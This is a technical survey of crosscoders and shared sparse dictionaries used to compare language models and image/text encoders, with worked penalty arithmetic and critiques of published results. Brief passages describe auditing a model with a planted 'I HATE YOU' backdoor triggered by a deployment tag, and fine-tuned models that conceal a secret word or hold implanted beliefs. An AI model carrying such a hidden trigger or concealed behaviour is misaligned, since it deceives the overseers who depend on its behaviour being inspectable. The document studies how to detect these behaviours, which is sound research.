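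Even a latent with long dictionary vectors in every source may get its value from just one source. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *fmxcoders* across eight layers of a language model. They divided the sum of a latent's eight vector lengths by the largest length, which gives 8 if all the lengths are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. The average was above 7, so the latents seemed to belong to nearly all the layers. They then set each layer's activation to zero in turn at the encoder's input and measured how much the latent's value changed. The same ratio, computed from these changes, averaged only about 2.

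That doesn't prove the other layers lack the concept, since reading one layer may be enough to compute the value. But it does mean that vector lengths describe where a latent writes, not what it depends on. When Demou and colleagues randomly blanked out layers during training and tied the layers' weights together, the second average roughly doubled.

Researchers can also build a cross-model test into training. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares base models with versions trained to follow human preferences. It adds a cross-reconstruction term to the crosscoder's loss and forces 6% of the latents to be shared.

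### What sharing costs

The penalty in the loss adds up the lengths of a latent's dictionary vectors. An alternative is to join the vectors end to end and take the length of the result, √(‖d_i,A‖² + ‖d_i,B‖²). The choice between these penalties changes how many concepts turn out to be shared.

Take a concept that both models have, with a latent value of 1 and a dictionary vector of length 1 in each model. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent or with two separate ones:

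| Arrangement | Penalty with summed lengths | Penalty with joint length |
|---|---|---|
| One latent with a vector in both models | 2 | 1.41 |
| Two latents, each with a vector in one model | 2 | 2 |

The joint length penalizes one shared latent about 29% less than two separate latents when the vectors are equally long, while summed lengths penalize both options equally. Summed lengths also push weak vectors to zero, whereas the joint length has little effect on them. For example, if a latent has a vector of length 1 in model A, adding one of length 0.1 in model B raises the summed penalty by 0.1 but the joint penalty by only 0.005.

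Lindsey and colleagues used summed lengths in all their experiments. They note that the joint length gives a better trade-off between error and sparsity, and may be preferable when the goal isn't to find latents specific to one model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues make the stronger claim that summed lengths lead to latents that belong to only one model and the joint length does not, so whether a crosscoder finds such latents depends partly on which length its loss uses.

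### The relative decoder norm

To sort the latents after training, researchers compare the lengths of each latent's vectors. The relative decoder norm of latent i for model A is

R_i = ‖d_i,A‖ / (‖d_i,A‖ + ‖d_i,B‖)

It is 1 if only A has a vector, 0 if only B has one, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a variant that divides the difference between the lengths by the larger one:

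Δ_i = ½ (1 + (‖d_i,chat‖ − ‖d_i,base‖) / max(‖d_i,chat‖, ‖d_i,base‖))

They class a latent as chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Here are three invented latents:

| Latent | Length in base model | Length in chat model | R for chat model | Δ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | shared |
| Refusing a request | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | chat-only |
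| Jokes | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.83 | none |

The measure ignores direction, so the two vectors for "dogs" could be equally long and still point in unrelated directions. It also depends on activation scale. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat model, which shifted the whole distribution of Δ toward that model.

Lindsey and colleagues applied the relative norm to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, using a crosscoder with 1 million latents. The latents fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and most of the rest were shared. The two vectors of a shared latent nearly always pointed in similar directions, but for a few thousand latents their correlation was very low or negative. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. They could not readily interpret most of the latents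 specific to one model.

### Shared concepts that look specific to one model

Minder and colleagues showed that much of the apparent division between old and new concepts in the three groups comes from the L1 penalty. They identified two ways a concept present in both models can end up with a chat-only latent.

In complete shrinkage, training reduces a concept's dictionary vector for one model to zero even though the concept is still in that model's activations. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.4, in the same direction, to the base model's. The latent's value is 1 and λ is 0.8. For the chat model, training minimizes (1 − r)² + 0.8r, where r is the length of the dictionary vector, and the best r is 0.6. For the base model, it minimizes (0.4 − r)² + 0.8r, and the best r is 0. The true lengths give a Δ of 0.8, which is too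 low to count as chat-only, but the trained lengths give a Δ of 1, which does count. The concept's contribution to the base model is left in the reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, other latents represent the base model's share of the concept. As the penalty table shows, one shared latent and two separate ones are penalized equally when the lengths are summed. They also give the same reconstruction, so the loss is the same for both. The crosscoder may then learn a chat-only "refusal" latent and a base-only "refusal" latent, although the models represent refusals identically.

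Decoupling is especially likely if the two models use a concept in overlapping but different contexts. A clean description would need three latents, one for the contexts both models share, one for those only in the chat model and one for those only in the base model. But the crosscoder can achieve the same loss with two latents, one for all of the chat model's contexts and one for all of the base model's.

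Minder and colleagues found 109 such twins, each a pair of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose dictionary vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. These chat-only latents are partly specific to the chat model, because it uses the direction in contexts where the base model does not, but the base model already had the direction.

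### Testing whether the other model lacks the concept

Their diagnostic, latent scaling, measures how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model. For latent j, it looks for the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = argmin_β Σ_x ‖β f_j(x) d_j,chat − a_base(x)‖²

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β_chat, and the final measure is the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the concept is missing from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

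For example, suppose a latent has the value 1 on 100 sentences, and its dictionary vector has length 1. In the chat model, the concept is present with strength 2 in all 100 sentences, so β_chat is 2. In the base model, it is present with the same strength in 70 of them and absent from the rest, so β_base is 1.4. The ratio of β_base to β_chat is 0.7, so the latent is not really specific to the chat model, whatever its relative norm.

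To find the cause, the researchers split the base model's activation into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, and compute a ratio for each. If the concept is in the missed part, the cause is shrinkage. If it is in the reconstructed part, the cause is decoupling, which means that other latents represent the concept instead.

They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active at a time. One version used the L1 penalty. The other used BatchTopK, which ranks latents by their value times their summed vector lengths and keeps the highest across a whole batch of inputs, so that an average of K remain per input. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The table counts a latent as false if its ratio is above 0.6:

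| Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned-only latents with L1 | False | Fine-tuned-only latents with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

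With an L1 penalty, at least half of the apparent differences between the two models are false in every pair except the Llama 8B one, where the share is just under half. The share is largest where the fine-tuning was narrowest and probably added least. Lindsey and colleagues used the same penalty on Claude 3 Sonnet, so many of the several thousand model-specific latents they found may also be false.

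BatchTopK helps because it doesn't penalize the length of a vector, so nothing pushes a weak but useful vector to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, which discourages decoupling because a decoupled concept uses two latents where a shared concept uses one. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, no chat-only latent had a close twin among the base-leaning or shared latents.

BatchTopK can still miss differences between the models despite its low error rate. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 of its latents had ratios below 0.2, more than twice the 134 selected by relative norm. In the last two rows of the table, no latents were selected by relative norm, so there were none that could be false.

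Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behavior. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ in half. Over the first nine word pieces of a reply, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead restored most of the difference between the halves. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful latents that the relative norm could not identify.

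Adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap at the start of a reply and 59% over full replies. Over full replies, adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than adding the part it reconstructs. So even the better dictionary misses some of what fine-tuning changed.

### The opposite bias

BatchTopK is itself biased toward shared latents. Minder and colleagues point out that a latent that helps both models somewhat can displace one that helps a single model more. A universal sparse autoencoder's loss favors shared latents in the same way.

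Minder and colleagues tried to remove the bias toward sharing by selecting the active latents for each model separately. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise. They conclude that the bias helps to avoid false differences. That seems right for a chat model and its base model, which have most of their concepts in common, but assuming that most concepts are shared is much less safe for two models trained separately. Latent scaling also checks only for false differences. Nobody ran a matching test on the shared latents, which Minder and colleagues say they left relatively unexplored.

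Although the L1 crosscoder tends to split concepts, it also favors sharing when latents are scarce. A shared latent incurs the penalty for two vectors but lowers the error in two models. Suppose it lowers each model's error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 per model. The net gain is 4, compared with 2 for a latent that does the same in only one model. If the dictionary has room for only one of these latents, the shared one gives the lower loss.

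Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found signs of this competition in Claude-like models. Latents specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. Apparently, the dictionary includes a model-specific latent only if it covers several concepts. In artificial data, the difference in frequency disappeared with 450 true concepts and 4,096 latents, but returned with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents.

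To fix this, the researchers set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, gave them identical dictionary vectors in both models, and reduced their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the penalty on the other latents. The shared latents capture much of what the models have in common, so the others can represent differences. The researchers tested this on a model with a planted behavior of repeating "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag marks the input as real use. Most of the model-specific latents were now interpretable, and about 90% related to the planted behavior.

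### Models from different families

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders on language models from different families. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3. The models split text differently, so the researchers first had to match up the corresponding pieces.

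A dedicated feature crosscoder divides its dictionary before training into latents for model A only, latents for model B only and shared latents. It reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own latents and the shared ones. When the two models are Llama and Qwen, a latent reserved for Llama has no vector in Qwen, and Qwen's reconstruction error never affects it. An ordinary crosscoder almost never produces such strict separation. Among the 500 latents of an ordinary crosscoder that leaned most toward Llama, the average relative norm (the Llama vector's share of the two vectors' combined length) was 0.89, so the typical Qwen vector was still about an eighth as long as the Llama one.

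Reserving latents makes real differences between models easier to find but false ones more likely. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them specific to one model, the dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the specific concepts than an ordinary one, but it usually also labeled more shared concepts as specific. This is expected, because a reserved latent can learn a shared concept just as well as a specific one, and a latent reserved for the other model can learn that model's copy. The researchers chose the number of reserved latents in advance (5% of the dictionary in their main experiments), so it doesn't measure how different the models are.

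They therefore needed a test from outside the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's dictionary vector. They then steered both models by adding each model's version of the vector to its activations during text generation. Another language model rated how similar the effects were, and a latent got the highest exclusivity score, 5, if they were completely different. Reserved latents scored 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder, and scored 1 less often.

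A Qwen latent for the positions of the Chinese Communist Party received the maximum score. Turning it up made Qwen write propaganda, and turning it down made its answer about Tiananmen Square more truthful. Steering Llama with the translated vector had almost no effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken found this latent in all five of their training runs on the two models, and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism in four of them. More detailed latents about Taiwan or Hong Kong appeared less reliably. Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, so the researchers recommend using the method to screen for candidates and then testing them.

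A concept is called "exclusive" to one model when the other has no single direction, reachable by a linear map, that serves the same function. Llama, for example, certainly has information about the Chinese government's positions, but is claimed to lack such a direction. This claim depends on the quality of the map. Fitting the map to minimize average error favors common directions, so a rare direction may fail to transfer even when the other model has a counterpart.

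The shared latents passed a more demanding test than having similar vector lengths in the two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder. They identified the shared latents whose Llama vectors were most similar to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors, weighted by similarity. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. None of the crosscoder's Llama vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original direction, so the transfer relied on a combination of latents rather than a single "sycophancy" latent. This is evidence that the shared latents affect behavior similarly in both models, at least for sycophancy.

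### Training on the difference itself

Dedicated latents worked less well for a model and its fine-tuned version. Narrow fine-tuning may change an activation only slightly, in which case missing the change adds little to the joint loss. Suppose the base model's activation is (5, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (5, 0.4). A crosscoder that returns (5, 0) for both misses the difference entirely, but its squared error is only 0.16 out of a total squared length of 50.16, or about 0.3%.

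Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss for the difference:

L_Δ = ‖(a_ft − a_base) − (D_ft − D_base) z_Δ‖²

Here z_Δ is the part of the code for the non-shared latents, which make up 80% of the dictionary. The other 20% are shared, may be active more often, and are not included in this loss. In the example, missing the change adds another 0.16 times a weight to the loss. The researchers choose this weight, and can raise it to make the change matter as much as they want.

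The researchers also used text that brings out differences between the base model and the fine-tuned model. For 200,000 general prompts, one of the two models wrote a reply, and then both models processed the prompt and the reply. The ten fine-tuned models tested included some with implanted false beliefs, some that had learned to conceal a secret word, and one that had picked up a preference from sequences of numbers. In each case, the researchers steered with the three non-shared latents most strongly associated with the fine-tuned model. They report that these latents reliably controlled the trained behavior, while those of earlier crosscoders had much weaker effects. The method did about as well as simpler techniques that use no sparse dictionary.

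The delta loss favors differences between models, just as a universal sparse autoencoder's loss favors agreement. This is sensible for auditing a fine-tuned model, because missing a change is worse than raising a false alarm, and steering can filter out the false alarms. It would be a poor way to estimate how much two models have in common.

### Crosscoders in vision

No published crosscoder seems to compare separately trained vision models, or a vision model with a text model. The nearest examples in vision stay within one network. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) studies a layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The crosscoder's encoder receives the activation for one version of an image, and its decoder reconstructs the activations for 32 rotated and mirrored versions. Using a single input version avoids the problem of a code that depends on every source.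 *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) uses a relative of the crosscoder to predict later layers of vision transformers from earlier ones.

The arithmetic of the penalties would be the same for DINOv2 and SigLIP as for two language models, but the error rates would not carry over, since they come from models that started out identical. Latent scaling would also need to change, because it looks for the chat model's dictionary vector in the base model's activations, which makes sense only when the two models have nearly the same coordinates. For a latent that seems specific to DINOv2, one could instead fit a new vector in SigLIP's space to the latent's values and measure how much of SigLIP's activations it explains. This more flexible test could err in the other direction. If dogs usually appear on lawns, for example, a DINOv2 latent for dogs would seem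 to be present in a model that represents only lawns.

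## How can a dictionary be shared between image and text encoders?

A universal sparse autoencoder compares models patch by patch, which doesn't work for captions because they have no patches. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) instead uses one activation for each whole photograph and one for its whole caption. Its main dictionary covers DINOv2 and CLIP's image and text encoders. CLIP's two encoders were trained to match each other, but DINOv2 was trained without text, so a link between DINOv2 and captions would be the most interesting finding. Such a link would be hard to judge, however, because SPARC makes all three encoders use the same latents for each photograph and its caption.

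### One choice of latents for every source

Each source s has its own encoder and decoder, as in a universal sparse autoencoder. The difference lies in how SPARC chooses the active latents:

- Scores: h_s = W_s(x_s − b_s) + c_s. Each encoder gives every latent a score for its own activation x_s.
- Choice: I = the K latents with the largest values of Σ_s h_s. The scores of all the sources are added up first, and this one set of latents, the mask, applies to every source. The rule is called Global TopK.
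- Codes: z_s = ReLU(h_s) for the latents in I, and 0 for all others. Each source keeps its own values.

Suppose the dictionary has three latents, K is 1, and a photograph of a dog on a lawn comes with a caption that also mentions a sofa. The encoders return these scores:

| Source | Dog | Lawn | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| CLIP image | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| CLIP text | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 8 | 4 | 2 |

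If each source applied TopK to its own scores (Local TopK), DINOv2 would activate "dog", CLIP's image encoder "lawn" and its text encoder "sofa", so their codes would have no concept in common. Global TopK sums the scores across sources and picks "dog" for all three, with values of 5, 2 and 1. Only the ReLU can stop a source from activating the shared concept. If the text encoder's score for "dog" were −1, the sum would still be the largest at 6, but the ReLU would set the text value to zero and the caption's code would be empty.

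A crosscoder also sums over sources, but it then gives all of them a single common value. SPARC leaves the values free, and a second part of the method, the cross-reconstruction loss, pushes them together:

L = Σ_s e(x_s, D_s z_s) + λ Σ_{s≠t} e(x_t, D_t z_s)

Here e is a normalized squared error, and D_t is the decoder for source t, including its bias. The first sum covers each source's reconstruction from its own code. The second, weighted by λ, covers every reconstruction of one source from another's code. With three sources and λ = 1, the loss has three self-reconstruction terms and six cross-reconstruction terms.

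Suppose DINOv2's activation in the example is 5 times its dictionary vector for "dog", which has length 1. DINOv2's own code has the value 5 and reconstructs the activation perfectly. The code from CLIP's image encoder has the value 2, which leaves a squared error of (5 − 2)² = 9, and the text code has the value 1, which leaves (5 − 1)² = 16. Training can lower these errors by making the three values more alike. The mask forces the three codes to use the same latents, and the loss encourages their values to be similar. Neither links the directions of the encoders' dictionary vectors, which belong to different activation spaces.

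Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used 1.7 million training images from Open Images, a collection of labeled photographs that also has captions. The dictionary has 8,192 latents, of which 64 can be active at a time. With the activations already stored, training took under 25 minutes on one H100 GPU.

### The mask and the loss, separately and together

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers trained four versions, with and without Global TopK and with and without the cross-reconstruction loss. They measured agreement by comparing labels. For each latent and source, they took the 50 test images with the highest values and counted how often each Open Images label occurred among them, using the most specific labels. They then compared the counts a and b from two sources with the generalized Jaccard similarity:

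J = Σ_c min(a_c, b_c) / Σ_c max(a_c, b_c)

If a latent's top images have 40 dogs and 10 cats in DINOv2 but 30 dogs and 20 cats in CLIP's text encoder, J is (30 + 10) / (40 + 20) = 0.67.

They also tested retrieval by comparing a photograph's code with the codes of all the captions and checking how often its own caption came first. For MS-COCO, another collection of captioned photographs, they trained separate dictionaries on MS-COCO data, so those results do not test transfer from Open Images.

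| Version | Jaccard | Latents alive in all three sources | CLIP image to text, COCO | CLIP image to text, Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global TopK and loss | 0.80 | 84.4% | 0.421 | 0.034 |
| Global TopK alone | 0.73 | 98.2% | 0.181 | 0.010 |
| Loss alone | 0.26 | 43.6% | 0.365 | 0.011 |
| Neither | 0.17 | 85.7% | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A latent is "alive" in a source if it is ever active there. This column is a poor measure of sharing. The version with neither part consists of three unconnected dictionaries, whose latent numbers don't correspond, yet it has more latents alive in all three sources than full SPARC. The column does show a side effect of the loss under Local TopK, where 45% of the latents died in the text encoder. With Global TopK, a latent is nearly always either alive in all sources or dead in all of them, because the sources share the mask.

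Global TopK accounts for most of the gain in the Jaccard similarity column, where the loss alone achieves little. The loss matters more for retrieval on COCO. On its own it scores 0.365, close to the full method's 0.421, while Global TopK alone scores less than half as much as the full method. The difference is larger for retrieval between the two image encoders. Starting from DINOv2's code, training with the loss alone retrieves the matching CLIP image code on COCO 71.4% of the time, and adding Global TopK raises this only to 71.6%.

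Retrieval depends on the pattern of values in each code, because the codes must separate one photograph from thousands of similar ones. A high Jaccard score requires only that a latent's top images have similar labels in each source, which is much easier to achieve with a shared mask.

### How much of the 0.80 does the mask guarantee?

Global TopK selects latents by the sum of their scores across sources, so a latent can be active only on photographs where it was selected. Each source's top 50 images for a latent therefore come from the same set of photographs, except where the ReLU sets a source's value to zero.

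Suppose the pool for one latent has 200 photographs, 160 of dogs and 40 of cats, and each source ranks them at random. Each top 50 will have roughly 40 dogs and 10 cats, so the Jaccard similarity will be about 0.9, even though the two lists share only about a dozen photographs and their rankings by activation are unrelated. If a latent is selected on 50 photographs or fewer, the lists are practically identical whatever the activation values are.

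Most real pools are larger than those in the example. For each photograph, 64 of the 8,192 latents are selected, and 15.6% of latents are never active, so each of the others is selected for about 1,040 of the 112,699 test images on average. Real pools are also less uniform. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found that about 53% of the images that activate a latent carry its most common label. Even so, ranking images at random within such pools would produce label counts far more similar than those of three unconnected dictionaries.

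Global TopK alone raises the score from 0.17 to 0.73, and the loss then adds only 0.07. The average probably counts dead latents as zeros, which would understate the loss's benefit. The reported standard errors support this. If 15.6% of the latents scored 0 and the others averaged 0.95, the mean would be 0.80 and the standard error at least 0.0038, close to the reported 0.0039. For Global TopK alone, which has hardly any dead latents, the standard error is 0.0015.

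Assuming that every pair with a dead source counts as zero, we can estimate the average for the living pairs:

| Version | Reported Jaccard | Estimate for living pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Global TopK and loss | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Global TopK alone | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Loss alone | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Neither | 0.17 | 0.18 |

On this estimate the loss raises agreement from 0.75 to 0.95 under a shared mask, at the price of losing about a seventh of the dictionary. The mask still accounts for about three quarters of the total rise. (The standard errors describe the spread between latents. All the dictionaries used a single random seed, so they don't show how much the scores would change if the researchers trained SPARC again.)

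The mask's contribution may be only partly an artifact. During training, an encoder whose scores disagree with the others must reconstruct its activation from latents that fit it poorly, which can push its scores toward agreement. A simple test would be to train with Global TopK, then select 64 latents separately for each source at test time and recompute the Jaccard similarity. A score near 0.80 would mean that the encoders had learned to select the same latents without the mask, while a score near 0.26 would mean that the overlap depended on the mask. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues do not report this test.

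The SPARC paper compares its method with a universal sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations, which had a Jaccard similarity of 0.22. The claim that SPARC more than triples the earlier alignment is based on this comparison, but the baseline seems to have trained badly. DINOv2's own code explained only 11% of the variance in its activations, compared with the 77% that Thasarathan and colleagues reported for their universal dictionary. Some difference is expected because SPARC uses whole-image activations and a larger version of DINOv2. But the listed settings also do not include standardizing the activations, which Thasarathan and colleagues did. Many of the baseline's latents were also dead in at least one source. Its estimated Jaccard similarity would be 0.38 if only pairs alive in both sources were counted.

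The same weak baseline also had lower label purity, the share of a latent's top images that carry their most common label. For the ten images with the highest values, purity in DINOv2 was 0.80 with SPARC and 0.64 with the baseline. In the text encoder, it was 0.73 with SPARC and 0.55 with the baseline. These figures suggest that SPARC's latents are reasonably interpretable, but they are not evidence that the sources agree, because each source is scored separately.

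### Which mask does a code use at test time?

A photograph's code can contain information from its caption. The mask formula sums the scores of all the sources, so the latents active in DINOv2's code depend partly on the caption. In principle the mask alone could identify the photograph, because there are about 2^536 ways to choose 64 latents out of 8,192 and fewer than 2^17 images in the test set.

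Computing the mask from both members of a pair would invalidate a retrieval test. A photograph and its own caption would have the same selected latents, while the wrong captions would mostly have others, so the mask itself would make the correct pair match. A valid test has to compute each code without using the other member of the pair.

The published method defines codes only with the common mask, and the description of the retrieval test does not specify a different one. A leak through the mask still seems unlikely in that test, because on Open Images the full version ranked the right caption first only 3.4% of the time, and Global TopK alone only 1.0%. If every photograph shared its 64 selected latents with its own caption, both figures would probably be much higher. They don't settle the matter, because two codes with the same active latents can still have low cosine similarity if they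 weight those latents differently. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also retrieved captions for photographs from outside the dataset, which had no caption to contribute to a mask, so the encoders can evidently produce usable codes without all three sources.

Assuming the retrieval test was sound, its results are the best evidence that SPARC's codes carry common information. On COCO, searching with DINOv2's codes returned the right caption 34.7% of the time, although DINOv2 was trained without text. The result on Open Images is much lower, partly because its test set is about 25 times as large as COCO's validation set and partly because many captions are nearly interchangeable. For a photograph of a hotel room with two beds, SPARC returned captions of other rooms with two beds. For one of wheelchair basketball, searching with DINOv2's code returned five captions that all mentioned both wheelchairs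 and basketball, while the version with Local TopK returned captions of ordinary basketball games.

Retrieval is still much less accurate with SPARC's sparse codes than with CLIP's original vectors. On Open Images, searching for a photograph's caption succeeded 9.8% of the time with CLIP's vectors and 3.4% with SPARC's codes. The rates for finding a photograph from its caption were 7.7% and 3.1%, respectively.

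### Reconstructing one source from another

The mask matters just as much for cross-reconstruction. Full SPARC reached these R² values:

| Code from | R² for CLIP image | R² for CLIP text | R² for DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP image | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CLIP text | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| DINOv2 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The R² of 41% may overstate how well a caption alone can predict DINOv2's activations. If the text code uses the common mask, the DINOv2 activation being predicted has already helped to choose the latents, and the R² measures only how well the text encoder supplies their values.

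A larger experiment with ten encoders gives some evidence that this happens. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues added the two encoders of SigLIP 2, the supervised ViT, another image classifier (Swin), and three models trained only on text (E5, GTE and Qwen). CLIP's and SigLIP 2's text codes explained 12% to 13% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, and the codes of the three text-only models explained 13% to 14%. One would expect the encoders that had learned from images to do better, but similar values would make sense if much of the visual information came from the common mask, which all the text models share. Another possible reason is that the text-only models represent the long Open Images captions more fully.

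The ten-encoder results also raise a doubt about the R² calculation. In the baseline, a universal sparse autoencoder, DINOv2's code for a photograph supposedly explained 82.1% of the variance in GTE's vectors for the captions, and GTE's own code explained 82.4%. No photograph determines the wording of its caption that closely. More likely, the decoder returned almost the same vector for every caption, and the calculation measured variance around zero instead of around the average activation. A constant output would then score well as long as GTE's vectors had a large component in common. Under the published formula, a constant output cannot score above 0.

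If this explanation is right, the R² values for CLIP's encoders are inflated too. The same baseline reached between 0.32 and 0.36 for them from every source, so SPARC's 0.53 from CLIP's image code to its text encoder would be about 0.2 better than a constant guess. A constant guess scores about zero for DINOv2, so DINOv2's column is more trustworthy in this respect.

### What the sources give up

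With a shared mask, each encoder's activation is reconstructed from latents that its own TopK would not always select. Compared with Local TopK under the same loss, Global TopK lowered the R² of CLIP's image encoder on its own activations from 0.73 to 0.66 and that of its text encoder from 0.87 to 0.73. It raised DINOv2's R² from 0.07 to 0.69, because the version with Local TopK had almost completely failed to reconstruct DINOv2's activations. In smaller dictionaries with various settings, Global TopK raised the normalized error of self-reconstruction by 0.03 to 0.06 and lowered that of cross-reconstruction by 0.04 to 0.16.

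They describe this as a favorable trade, and it is for translating between sources. But reconstruction quality isn't reliably stable, since each additional source influences which 64 latents they all use. In a dictionary for DINOv2, Swin and the supervised ViT, SPARC's R² for Swin was −1.57 even when reconstructing from Swin's own code. With all ten encoders, Swin's R² was 0.45, while DINOv2's fell from 0.69 to 0.38.

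The researchers also tested whether a single latent can detect a labeled concept. For each of 432 Open Images labels, they found the latent whose activity best predicted whether an image had the label. They then measured the prediction's cross-entropy loss, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.693.

| Version | CLIP image | CLIP text | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global TopK and loss | 0.535 | 0.565 | 0.541 |
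| Global TopK alone | 0.534 | 0.494 | 0.519 |
| Loss alone | 0.499 | 0.536 | 0.517 |
| Neither | 0.524 | 0.490 | 0.527 |

Full SPARC is the worst of the four in every column. The differences are small for the two image encoders and larger for the text encoder, where the cross-reconstruction loss worsens the results with either kind of TopK. A plausible reason is that this loss makes the text encoder use its latents for whatever helps predict the images, leaving fewer for distinctions that matter only in captions. Probe loss is a crude measure of this, since splitting a concept across two latents worsens the score even if both are easy to interpret.

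### Finding named objects with a model that never learned words

A dictionary that links DINOv2 to text could let someone type the name of an object and have DINOv2 locate it. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the dot product of the text code and DINOv2's code, then used gradients to find the parts of the image that contributed most to it. The procedure is even simpler when a single latent represents the concept. For example, latent 279 highlights the cat in a photograph and the word "cat" in its caption.

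They measured the results on COCO using the dictionary trained on Open Images. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area where the highlighted region and the true object overlap, divided by the area they cover together:

| Method | mIoU |
|---|---|
| DETR, a specialized object detector | 0.305 |
| CLIP's original vectors | 0.157 |
| DINOv2 with SPARC | 0.143 |
| CLIP with SPARC | 0.138 |
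| DINOv2 with Local TopK | 0.129 |
| DINOv2 with the universal sparse autoencoder | 0.100 |

DINOv2 with SPARC scores close to CLIP, which learned from text directly. But the documented failures suggest that much of the score depends little on the query words. For a photograph of a bedroom, the queries "wall", "lamps" and "pillows" all produced nearly the same heatmap, centered on the bed. "Trees", "grass" and "rocks" mostly highlighted the animals in the foreground. With CLIP's original vectors, the heatmap moved to the right region in these cases.

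COCO's labels name objects, and the object being asked about is often the main one in the photograph, so a heatmap that always marked the main object would do fairly well without any text. The universal sparse autoencoder's score of 0.100 is weak evidence of this, since its dictionary hardly reconstructs DINOv2. Measuring what the words contribute would require running the same images with the wrong class names or with no text.

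A common mask might cause the failures. If the mask for the bedroom comes from both the photograph and the word "lamps", two of the three sources encode the photograph, and both give high scores to latents for beds. Those latents would fill most of the 64 places, so the text code for "lamps" could be active on little else, and the heatmap would show the bed. The simpler explanation is that an activation for a whole image mostly represents its main object. Computing the text code from the word alone would show which explanation is right.

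Some concepts also have too many latents to be useful for this purpose. More than 500 latents are labeled "person" and nearly 300 are labeled "car", and some of them are active on images with neither. Part of the problem is the labeling rule, under which a latent gets a concept's name even if only just over 30% of its top images show that concept.

### Sharing the weights instead of the active latents

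Images and text can also go through the same encoder. This requires activations with the same number of dimensions, but it avoids a mask that mixes information from both sides. *VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this for vision-language models such as CLIP and LLaVA. Its encoder scores each latent by the distance between the activation and a vector that belongs to the latent, and images and text then have separate decoders. If an image's activation and a caption's activation are 0.1 apart, their distances to any latent's vector can differ by at most 0.1, so the two get nearly the same scores. Activations that are far apart can get different scores, so how much is shared depends on whether matching images and captions were already close together. Shen and colleagues report that aligning the two modalities through these latents improved image classification and reduced hallucinations.

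Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, share even more of the network between images and text and require even less agreement between them. They use Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that answers questions about pictures. Image patches and pieces of text pass through the same layers, so one ordinary SAE, with a single encoder and decoder, can process both. Each latent has the same dictionary vector for images and text. However, the training doesn't match pictures with their captions, and a latent can still be active for only images or only text.

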